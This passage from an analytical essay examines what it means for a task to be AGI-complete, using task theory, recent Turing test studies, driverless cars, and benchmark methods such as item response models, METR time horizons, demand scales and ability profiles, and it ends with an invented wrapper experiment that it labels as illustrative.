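Several of these difficulties come from describing tasks one at a time, in whatever terms suit each of them. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, contrast this with aeronautics, where an engineer can change the wind speed in a simulation and understand what the change means for the aircraft. They want a theory that can compare tasks, split them into parts, build new ones from old, and estimate the time, energy and other resources they need. Their proposal for physical tasks starts from four definitions:

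- A **world** is a set of variables with starting values, permitted ranges and rules for how they change.
- A **body** consists of the variables that an agent can read and those it can set.
- A **problem** is a starting state together with states to reach and states to avoid.
- A **task** is a problem that someone assigns to an agent, including the way they explain it.

Their worked example is a car of mass 2 on a frictionless road. It starts at position 2 with 10 units of energy, and must pass position 10 in under five seconds with some energy left. They give two plans. Full power gets the car there in 2.863 seconds but uses all the energy in the first second. A power of 0.15 saves most of the energy but takes 9.865 seconds. Neither plan meets the goal, but a constant power of 2.25 does, taking the car past position 10 just after four seconds with nearly one unit of energy left. Anyone can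 check this with a calculator, because the task is fully specified.

Thórisson and colleagues also suggest measuring difficulty without a growth rate, by the share of all possible action sequences that solve the problem. If one sequence in 100 solves the first half of a job and one in 100 solves the second, one in 10,000 solves both. But this measures how unlikely random actions are to succeed, which can differ greatly from how hard the task is for someone who knows what to do. Random typing has a one in ten billion chance of producing a particular ten-digit number, but a person who knows the number can type it in a few seconds.

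They conclude that no full task theory exists yet, and they expect even washing the dishes to involve many variables. Their definitions also fix the goal states before the task starts, so they do not cover the case of the researcher who discovers the booking errors.

### Time, bodies, trust and legal standing

Even a perfect text solver could not complete the clinic project with text alone. Somebody has to visit the clinic, and a six-month trial of a remedy takes six months however quickly the solver answers. Thórisson and his co-authors insist that any model of a real task should include time and energy, and where necessary money, materials and manpower. They include the agent's body in the task's description so that nobody mistakes a failure caused by missing hands for a failure of intelligence.

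The list does not include trust or legal standing. A patient who misses appointments because he drinks may admit it to a nurse he has known for years, but not to a stranger or a machine. And if the law allows the clinic to release records only to a person who can be held legally responsible, a solver without that standing could write a flawless application and still not get them.

A reduction could include a person who makes the visits and signs the forms, since the solver can't. This doesn't undermine the reduction if the person only follows instructions. But signing a form may commit the person to reading the proposal and vouching for it, and a good interviewer has to judge when to press a question and when to wait. The person would then contribute some of the skill that the solver is supposed to supply.

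Legal standing is easier to separate from ability than trust is. Parliament could pass a law letting machines hold medical records, and the machines would be no more capable than before. A definition can therefore compare a person and a machine that have the same permissions. Giving them the same trust is harder, because people earn trust partly by doing the work well.

### Rewriting the clinic project

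A better definition could remove many of these obstacles. For the clinic project, it might specify:

- **Distribution:** the research jobs that clinics in one region commissioned last year, all equally likely.
- **Resources:** three months, £10,000, and an employee who makes visits and signs forms on instruction.
- **Input:** the full history of the project, sent to the solver before each decision.
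- **Score:** the share of appointments that patients miss over the following year, compared with similar clinics.

This version has a definite sample of tasks, allows interaction, and provides most of the resources. It does not need growth rates, but reductions with fixed limits cannot be chained the way polynomial-time reductions can.

The missing answer key and the changing goal are harder to remove. The score arrives a year after the project ends, and it rewards the wrong things. The researcher could score very well by advising the clinic to strike off every patient who misses two appointments. A rule against this would still let her recommend heavy fines, which might keep poorer patients from booking at all. Each new rule needs someone to decide what the clinic should care about, and the manager hired the researcher partly to help him decide that. Some trust would still have to come from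 the employee.

A task could be complete for all jobs in this rewritten form without being complete for the jobs people do. To show that it is also complete for those jobs, we would need a reduction from the original clinic project to the rewritten one, and whoever carried out the reduction would have to choose the goal and the score.

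## Judging a claim that a task is AGI-complete

People have called tasks AI-complete since the 1980s, and machines now do several of those tasks well. Whether this counts against the label depends on what each person meant by it. According to the glossary on LessWrong, an online forum, solving an AI-complete problem is equivalent to creating AGI, but people mostly use the term to convey how difficult a problem is. Nothing could refute a claim that loose, so anyone testing it against what machines have done must first make it precise.

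### Five questions

1. Which claim does the speaker mean: that a solver for the task would give us all the others, that only a general intelligence could do the task, or that nobody will automate it before AGI exists?
2. Which exact version of the task does the claim cover, and how well must a machine do it?
3. Which people set the standard, and what tools and how much time do they get?
4. What reduction does the speaker offer, and does it fail, as it should, when a poor solver replaces a good one?
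5. What observation would show that the claim is false?

Different kinds of claim require different refutations. A requirement claim is false if a machine does the task but fails a test of generality that both sides accepted beforehand. A timing claim is false if someone automates the task before any system meets an agreed definition of AGI. A reduction claim is harder to refute, because someone could still find a better reduction. The fair test is to connect the proposed reduction to a solver that does the task at the agreed quality, then try it on other tasks. If the speaker hasn't proposed a reduction, the claim can't be tested yet.

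*AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Yampolskiy, 2012) contains a proposal on which to try the questions. Yampolskiy imagines an inventor who has secretly built an AGI and wants to prove it without revealing the design. He proposes a test too large for people to have done the work, such as describing 100 billion random images in two minutes, with human graders checking a random sample. He also suggests having the AGI write a book as good as those of human authors, and a program that simulates human-level intelligence.

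Yampolskiy defines completeness by reductions, but he offers no reduction for describing images. Here he takes completeness to mean that only a person or a machine with human-level intelligence could solve the problem. That is a claim about what the task requires, and a reduction would not support it. The task is also unclear, since a "detailed description and explanation" of a cartoon might cover only the objects in it or might also say why it is funny. The graders compare the answers with what a person would write, which is a fairly ordinary human standard.

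A fast program that could only caption images would refute the claim that captioning is AGI-complete. The test is large enough to rule out human labor, since each of the world's seven billion people would have to describe about 14 images in two minutes, but passing it would not show that the machine was general. Yampolskiy notes that writing a program that simulates human intelligence is currently too hard for people, so by his own definition that task isn't complete.

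### Mueller's prediction

Mueller's 1987 statement that solving any one AI problem would let us solve all the others is easy to test if we take it literally, because one solved problem and one unsolved problem are enough to refute it. Chess was a standard AI problem when he wrote, and chess programs have since overtaken every human player, but they still can't translate text. Reading distorted words is another example. If these count as AI problems, the statement is false.

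A defender could reply that they never did. Latent Space's *What is AGI-hard*, a late-2022 essay from a newsletter for AI engineers, quotes a remark often attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "Artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet." By that definition, a problem stops counting as AI as soon as someone solves it, so Mueller's prediction can never fail.

A more reasonable version is that only some AI problems are complete. Anyone who holds this view has to name the complete ones before seeing the results. Several people did, and of the problems they named, the Turing test now has the most detailed results.

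### The Turing test since 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported that a language model had passed a three-party test. In May 2026 they published a fuller version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which added a longer test. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and a machine side by side for at most five minutes. The machine won if the interrogator took it for the person, so it would win 50 per cent of games if interrogators guessed at random.

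The participants in the five-minute games were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from a paid online panel. Some of the language models received only background information, such as recent news, and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, that of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that the interrogators were paying attention.

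| Machine | Win rate, five minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

GPT-4.5 did far better with the persona. Without it, the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the result, since every AI system needs some form of instruction, but they accept that the models could not easily work out on their own how to seem human.

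*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, and no time limit. Interrogators identified the human correctly in 36 of 37 games, taking about 14 minutes on average. The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why machines passed in other studies, but their data give this little support, because the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. The model and its prompt are more likely explanations. The researchers told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, nearly the opposite of the persona that worked for GPT-4.5.

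They also ran the game that Turing used to introduce his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games (43 per cent). They interpret Turing as saying that a machine passes if interrogators do no better against it than in this game. GPT-5 would roughly meet that standard, since interrogators in the 15-minute test were right 41 per cent of the time. However, the two studies used different people and different rules.

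A later test without a time limit also favours the machines. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting it to fail because models are trained on far less Finnish than English. They gave the model the same description of the experiment as the human participants and had it write its own role prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. Of the 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

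With so few games, the true accuracy of judges who reached a verdict could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Although the games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, judges asked only about five questions on average. Still, a model that writes its own successful prompt has overcome much of the weakness that Jones and Bergen found in 2025.

Speech is still harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that hold spoken conversations, human judges classified the dialogues correctly about 73 per cent of the time. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45 per cent, and the best reached 63. Yampolskiy lists judging a Turing test as another probably complete task. If passing and judging were both complete and current systems could already pass, they should judge better than this, though the comparison is rough because the passing result comes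 from text and the judging result from speech.

Another test is to imitate a particular person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to impersonate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with two anonymous players and tried to pick out the real author. They chose the author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system played against a friend who was also impersonating the author, they chose the system in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules also helped the impersonators, because players had to discuss topics like rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper and could not ask personal questions unrelated to the topic.

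None of these results provides the oracle that Yampolskiy's proof needs. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games, while 61 per cent included small talk. Interrogators tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it did not know something. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. As with Eugene Goostman, a machine that passes this way need not answer questions well.

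The results count more directly against the requirement claim. If only a general intelligence could pass a 15-minute test with untrained judges, then LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from 2024, was generally intelligent. Few people who called the test AI-complete would accept that. They could say they meant a much longer test with expert judges, which would be a good answer if they had said so at the time.

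### Driverless cars

The Latent Space essay grew out of an online exchange about self-driving cars. The musician Grimes suggested a quick fix, and a commentator known as roon answered that "perfect visual reasoning is AGI hard". No human driver has perfect visual reasoning, so a task that demands it isn't human-doable and cannot be AGI-complete. Such a task could still be AGI-hard, but a self-driving car may not need perfect visual reasoning.

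In March 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo was providing 500,000 paid driverless rides a week in ten US markets, twice as many as in April 2025, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. By late September its cars had covered 270 million miles without a driver and, by the company's own estimate, had prevented 841 crashes involving injuries (Waymo, 2026). Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as expecting a million trips a week by the end of the year.

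The cars still operate within fixed areas, whereas a person with a licence can drive in a town they have never seen. In another post, Waymo (2026) announced an expansion of nearly 250 square miles across five cities. The boundaries may partly reflect law and cost, so they don't show exactly what the cars can do.

Waymo's software drives paying passengers around cities but cannot prepare a tax return or hold a seminar. This refutes the requirement claim for that version of driving, unless the software counts as a general intelligence. It doesn't settle the claim for driving on every road in all weather. It also doesn't support the reduction claim, since nobody has proposed a way to convert other human tasks into driving tasks.

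### The record for six tasks

Vision is the clearest example of how much depends on the exact version of the task. Shapiro called it AI-complete in 1992, arguing that, "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough", interpreting an image correctly implies general intelligence. Interpretation can range from sorting photographs into categories, which neural networks did well by 2012, to explaining what a political cartoon meant to its first readers. Someone who chooses how broadly to define it after seeing the results can call vision either solved or unsolved.

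Shapiro argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. This argument is relevant to translation, but a system could have the knowledge and lack other abilities, such as planning a week's work. Yampolskiy lists machine translation itself among the probable complete tasks, citing Wikipedia.

Yampolskiy classified programming as AI-hard but not AI-complete. In 2012 he wrote that no program could do it outside strictly restricted domains. Language models now write working code from ordinary requests, but they have yet to meet the part of his definition about unstated requirements. Code can pass every automatic check and still not do what its author wanted, as happened with the textbook that AI translated into Lean. Programmers also have to operate other software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use published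 in June 2026, the best system fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks.

| Task | Who called it complete | What systems do now | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | The Jargon File in 1991, Shapiro in 1992 | Sort photographs, describe pictures, help to steer cars | Explaining an image as fully as a person could |
| Machine translation | Wikipedia by 2011, cited by Yampolskiy | GPT-4o chose the right French pronoun 97 per cent of the time in a 2025 test | Omissions, and texts whose grammar depends on a hard inference |
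| CAPTCHAs | Nobody, for distorted words, which their inventors called hard in 2003; Yampolskiy proposed complete ones in 2012 | Read distorted words better than people do | Books as good as those of human authors |
| Turing test | Yampolskiy in 2012 | Pass text tests of five and 15 minutes with untrained judges | Speech, expert judges, and correct answers to every question |
| Driving | roon in 2022 called the "perfect visual reasoning" it was said to need AGI-hard | Half a million paid rides a week in ten US markets | Every road and all weather that a licensed driver can manage |
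| Programming | Yampolskiy in 2012, as hard but not complete | Write working code from ordinary requests | Unstated requirements, and long jobs that use other software |

The table has no case of someone using a solver for one of these tasks to do the others by a reduction stated in advance. Most of the people in it were making requirement or timing claims, even when they used the vocabulary of completeness.

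### "AGI-hard" as advice to builders

Latent Space wanted a practical rule. The essay compares an AGI-hard product to an algorithm that would prove P equal to NP, and advises builders to treat such a product as impossible unless they also have a plan for building AGI. This is a timing claim, and some of its examples are specific enough to check:

- **A language tutor that adjusts to the learner.** The essayist tried an app built on GPT-3, which carried on in fluent Chinese although his own was halting. Chatbots now simplify their Chinese when a learner asks. A good tutor would notice the need without being asked, which is harder to test.
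- **A therapist at or above human level.** Many people now turn to chatbots for emotional support. This shows that the product is viable, but not that it works as well as a human therapist.
- **Art with a message.** The essay's example is a picture of a robot auctioning AI art while a girl struggles to sell a human painting for a dollar. Image generators can now draw such a scene from a description, but whoever writes the description supplies the message.
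- **Physical intuition.** Image generators in 2022 often drew people with too many hands, and they now rarely do. The essayist expected more training data to fix errors like this one by one, without giving AI an understanding of the physical world.
- **Conceptual intuition.** The essay asks whether AI could invent calculus from first principles or derive relativity. Nobody can run this test on a model that has read the textbooks. New mathematics is better evidence, such as the AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI announced.
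- **Turning an entry on a software team's task list into code.** The essayist felt that this was AGI-hard but could not say why. Coding systems now do it for many entries, though not reliably for all.

A builder who followed the advice in 2022 would have given up on tutoring and much of programming, where useful products arrived within a few years. The essay partly addresses this by suggesting that builders promise less, since an imperfect tool is still better than none. People treat NP-hard problems the same way. Delivery companies, for example, accept a route that is nearly the shortest.

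The essay also claims that AGI-hard problems are equivalent to simulating the world, uploading a mind and making a replica of a person. Yet a few lines earlier it says that AGI-hard problems may not be as hard as simulation. An equivalence needs a reduction in each direction, and the essay gives at most an informal argument for one. Making a replica of a person also has an easy version. The system that Wellyanto and colleagues built imitated one person in short chats with friends, which is far from reproducing everything that person could do.

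### Three explanations when one task falls

When machines can do a supposedly AGI-complete task but still can't do other human tasks, there are three possible explanations. The task may never have been AGI-complete, the machines may have done only an easier version of it, or they may already be general and fail at the other tasks because of poor prompts, missing tools or lack of effort.

The best evidence that a task was never AGI-complete is a system that can do it and was built for that task alone. Chess programs, programs that read distorted words, and Waymo's cars do their tasks but are useful for little else. They are strong evidence against the requirement claim for the versions of the tasks they perform. For the reduction claim, it matters whether anyone has a procedure for applying such a system to other tasks, and nobody has one for these three.

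To show that machines did only an easier version of a task, one has to point to a harder version on which they fail. The Turing test has several harder versions. When the test is done by voice, judges still recognise machines fairly well. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a study in which current methods for imitating a person failed to fool that person's acquaintances but did far better with strangers. For translation, the harder version includes sentences that require reasoning, and systems have left out part of the text when translating them.

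The evidence for generality is that one language model can translate, chat, write code and describe a picture, whereas each earlier success needed its own program. The evidence against it is that the results are uneven. GPT-4o chose French pronouns almost perfectly but did no better than ELIZA in the five-minute Turing test. The prompt explains part of this gap. Jones and Bergen report that in a simpler test, where judges talked to one partner at a time, GPT-4o passed for human 77 per cent of the time when prompted to adopt a persona. The best system fully completed only a fifth of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, and it's harder to blame the prompt for the rest unless someone finds one that lets the system complete them.

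Each of these explanations can be right about a different task. On present evidence, reading distorted words was never AGI-complete, machines passed an easier version of the Turing test than Yampolskiy's, and language models are general enough that "narrow" and "general" are both awkward descriptions of them.

### Changing the explanation after the event

People can switch between these explanations to protect a claim. Suppose a critic said in 2022 that driving was AGI-complete. If self-driving cars had kept failing, the critic would have called that support. When they succeed in ten markets, the critic says that city driving is an easier version of the task. If they later succeed everywhere, the critic can say that the software must have become general. Every outcome then fits the claim, so none is evidence for it. An enthusiast can likewise call every success a sign of generality and blame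 every failure on a bad prompt.

Distinguishing between versions of a task can be legitimate. The fast method for formulas with two literals per clause does not refute Cook's theorem, because the theorem states exactly which formulas it covers. "Driving" and "vision" have no such precise definition, so people can keep narrowing the claim to whatever machines cannot yet do.

The explanations also lead to different predictions, which people can record before the next result. If driving was never AGI-complete, specialised cars should continue to spread to harder roads without acquiring other skills. If the cars have mastered only an easier version of driving, they should stall at some harder version until machines can also do most other human work. If current language models are already general, better prompts and ordinary tools should raise their scores on tests like OSWorld 2.0 without new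 training.

A timing claim about driving could then read: "No company will offer a driverless car service that goes everywhere a licensed driver can go in the United States, in snow as well as sunshine, and causes no more injuries per mile than human drivers do, until a single AI system can complete 90% of a fixed list of office tasks." If the driving service comes first, the claim is false, and its author may not add new conditions, such as icy mountain passes, to the definition afterwards.

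## Classifying difficulty without a completeness proof

Nobody has proved that a natural human task is AGI-complete, but researchers and employers can still measure which tasks are harder than others and how close machines are to doing them. Without a reduction, though, they can't be sure that a solver for one task would help with another.

### Item response models

Educational testers developed item response theory to compare pupils who had sat different exams. Its simplest model gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, both on the same scale, and predicts

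success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))),

where exp(z) is e, about 2.718, to the power z. A test-taker with ability 1 who faces a question of difficulty 0 succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73 per cent. Against difficulty 2, the probability is 1/(1 + 2.718), or 27 per cent. When ability equals difficulty, it is 50 per cent.

In practice, we know the scores and have to infer the abilities and difficulties from them. Suppose model P scores 73 per cent on test X and 27 per cent on test Y. If we set X's difficulty to 0, P has ability 1 and Y has difficulty 2. Model Q took only test Y and scored 73 per cent, so its ability is 3. The formula predicts that Q would score 95 per cent on X. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions the same.

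Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses this approach to combine 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which multiplies the gap between a model's ability and that difficulty. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have difficulty 145.4. A model needs about 35 extra points of ability to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21.

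Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so the formula has to fill in the rest. They think the formula overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well yet. The weighting is also partly arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

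A more basic limitation is that these difficulties describe only how hard the benchmarks are for the models in the sample. The formula also assumes that a model with more ability does better on every benchmark, so it cannot represent a program that is excellent at chess but useless at translation. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own fields, and a reduction claim has to hold for those models too.

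### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it:

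1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve resembles the item response formula, with human time in place of difficulty. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent does not have an even chance on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

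METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This is a simple reduction, because a trivial program could send the problems one by one to a solver that can handle one-hour problems. Work counts as a long task only if nobody can easily split it up, such as debugging a program where fixing one fault reveals the next.

In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The set has too few long tasks, because even after METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took people eight hours or more. When an agent succeeds at nearly everything, there are few failures to help estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. One of the last estimates within the reliable range was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026)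 gives its 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

The human times for long tasks are also less certain because, as Cotra notes, more of them are guesses. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for errors in task lengths could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30 per cent, but it could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60 per cent.

Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. Making coffee and fixing a small bug might take a person the same time, but they differ greatly in difficulty for a machine.

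METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

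In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues, partly from AI companies' internal figures, that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. This suggests a 50 per cent horizon of a few hours at most, well below METR's 12 hours for an earlier model from another company. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used its own methods to estimate task lengths and success rates, but it supports Naam's point that a horizon measured on tidy tasks may not apply to untidy ones.

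### Demand scales

A time horizon shows how long a task takes people but not what makes it hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

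In the Sally-Anne test, for example, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. The task may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for working with numbers.

Zhou and his co-authors had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, following written instructions with examples for each level. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. Zhou's team then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. LLaMa-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding thousands of level 5 questions would lower its average score but leave this ability the same. Testing other models would not change it either, whereas the Epoch index can shift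 whenever a new model is added to the sample.

The scales can also explain failures. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. We would expect the model to fail because its second ability is too low. For finer predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. We can judge a predictor by how often it gives a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. A coin toss would do this half the time.

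| Questions used for testing | Right ordering, on average |
|---|---|
| From tasks used in training the predictor | 84% |
| From new tasks | 81% |
| From new benchmarks | 75% |

A language model trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text also reached 84 per cent, but only 79 per cent on new tasks. The ratings therefore describe something that carries over between tasks, though less well to entirely new benchmarks. Zhou and his co-authors attribute much of the decline to gaps in their question set, which is all text and includes few extremely hard questions.

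With several scales, some tasks cannot be ranked against each other, because one may need more reasoning and the other more knowledge. A task could still be at least as demanding as every other human task on all 18 scales, and a model that did it should then have enough of every ability to do the rest. This inference resembles completeness but is closer to a requirement claim than to a reduction claim, because it assumes that a machine doing the task uses the abilities a person would. A pocket calculator does arithmetic that few people can do in their heads, yet it cannot read a story about a shopping trip and work out the change.

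### Ability profiles

*A Definition of AGI* also measures several abilities, but its aim is to find the gaps between a machine and its model person, a well-educated adult. It takes its domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups with a general factor above them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the definition leaves out six physical and sensory domains, including touch and smell. Each of the ten remaining domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* gives these scores:

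| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Systems with the same total can be suited to very different work, so GPT-5's 57 per cent is not the share of human tasks it could do. A system with full marks in five domains and none in the other five would get 50, and so would one with half marks in all ten. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new. He doubts that such a system is generally intelligent, however high its total.

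*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so one zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 would score 0 overall, which seems too harsh. Raising its score for storing memories from 0 to 0.1 out of 10 would raise the geometric mean to 39 per cent. No single formula can suit every job, because jobs differ in how much they depend on each ability.

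Even a full score on all ten groups of tests would not prove completeness, because someone would still have to explain how to turn a job like the clinic project into questions of those kinds.

### One general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single number per person that predicts much of the variation in scores across the tests. If language models show the same pattern, that would not prove that their tasks are all versions of one problem, though it might suggest it.

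Ho and his co-authors rated each model's ability with a single number. That number accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. It also closely tracked METR's horizons. Still, they cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second factor in nearly the same data. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because many Claude models shared the profile it describes, being good at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics.

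Newer models also show that one number is not enough to describe a model's abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the overall index, but trails it by 164 to 167 on software benchmarks alone. This reversal is better evidence of separate abilities than uneven success rates are. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. One ability could explain both figures if the second kind of task is harder.

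The factors also depend on which models researchers include. Zhou and colleagues point out that two analyses of language models, only a few months apart, found different factors.

Even a perfect general factor would not show that one task reduces to another. Suppose ten companies each sell a package containing a chess program and a separate translation program, and richer companies make better versions of both. Across the ten packages, the chess and translation scores rise together because both depend on the company's budget, and one factor explains them all. Yet nobody can use the chess program to translate a letter. Language models may improve at many tasks together for a similar reason, since developers train newer models with more computing power and better methods.

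A reduction can also exist without any correlation. The story about Marie and Paul turns a good enough translator into a question-answering system, but a benchmark of ordinary questions would not reveal this.

A strong factor is more useful for predicting when tasks will be solved. If scores on two tasks have risen together for years, a system that masters one will probably be good at the other. That prediction could fail as soon as someone builds a system for only one of the tasks.

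### An experimental version of a reduction

We could test a reduction directly, instead of comparing scores, by connecting a solver for task A to a fixed, simple wrapper and measuring how well the combination does task B. The wrapper serves as the reduction, so a good score is evidence that B reduces to A. The following example is an illustration, not an established test, and all its numbers are invented.

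The three tasks are answering written questions, programming and correcting spelling. The pass mark is 80 out of 100. The figures in brackets are the scores of the same wrappers with a poor solver.

| Solver built for | Score on questions | Score on programming | Score on spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | – | 84 (12) | 93 (15) |
| Programming | 86 (11) | – | 91 (88) |
| Correcting spelling | 6 (5) | 2 (2) | – |

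The wrapper programs with the question-answering solver by prompting it for a program that would meet a given specification. It answers questions with the programming solver by requesting a program that prints the answer, as in Yampolskiy's reduction. Both combinations pass with a good solver and fail with a poor one, so the wrapper relies on the solver in both cases, and on these tests a system that can do either task can do the other.

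Spelling correction reduces to question answering, because the question-answering solver can correct a misspelled sentence when asked how it should read. The reverse reduction does not work, because the spelling corrector can fix the spelling of the judge's questions but can't answer them.

The programming solver's score on spelling is misleading. It gets 91, but the poor solver gets 88, so the wrapper must be correcting most of the mistakes itself, perhaps with a built-in dictionary. We should discard this wrapper, and could instead turn each spelling problem into a question and the question into a programming assignment. The combination would have to be measured, but if the two steps fail independently, it would score about 0.93 × 0.86, or 80 per cent, which is the pass mark.

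If we accept the invented results, question answering is complete for this class of three tasks, because people can do it and the other two tasks reduce to it. Programming may also be complete for the class, depending on that last measurement.

In a real test, the wrapper would have to meet the same limits as any other reduction, because wrappers can greatly affect the result. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with the benchmark's standard software wrapper, and 99.9 per cent with a wrapper designed for it. If testers could choose a new wrapper after each failure, they could mistake their own work for the solver's.

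They should also try several solvers for A, built in different ways, and report the worst result. At least one should have no training in B, because a general language model asked only to correct a question's spelling might also answer the question. That would show that the model can do both tasks, not that spelling correction helps with answering questions. They should also use enough test problems, because with only 100, a measured score of 84 is compatible with a true score of about 77, which would fail.

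A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a better wrapper might succeed where this one failed.

### The hardest task need not be complete

If grandmaster-level chess were added to the three tasks, it would be the hardest of the four on a human scale, because few people can play that well. But the entries in its row of the table would be close to zero, because chess moves can't be used to correct a sentence.

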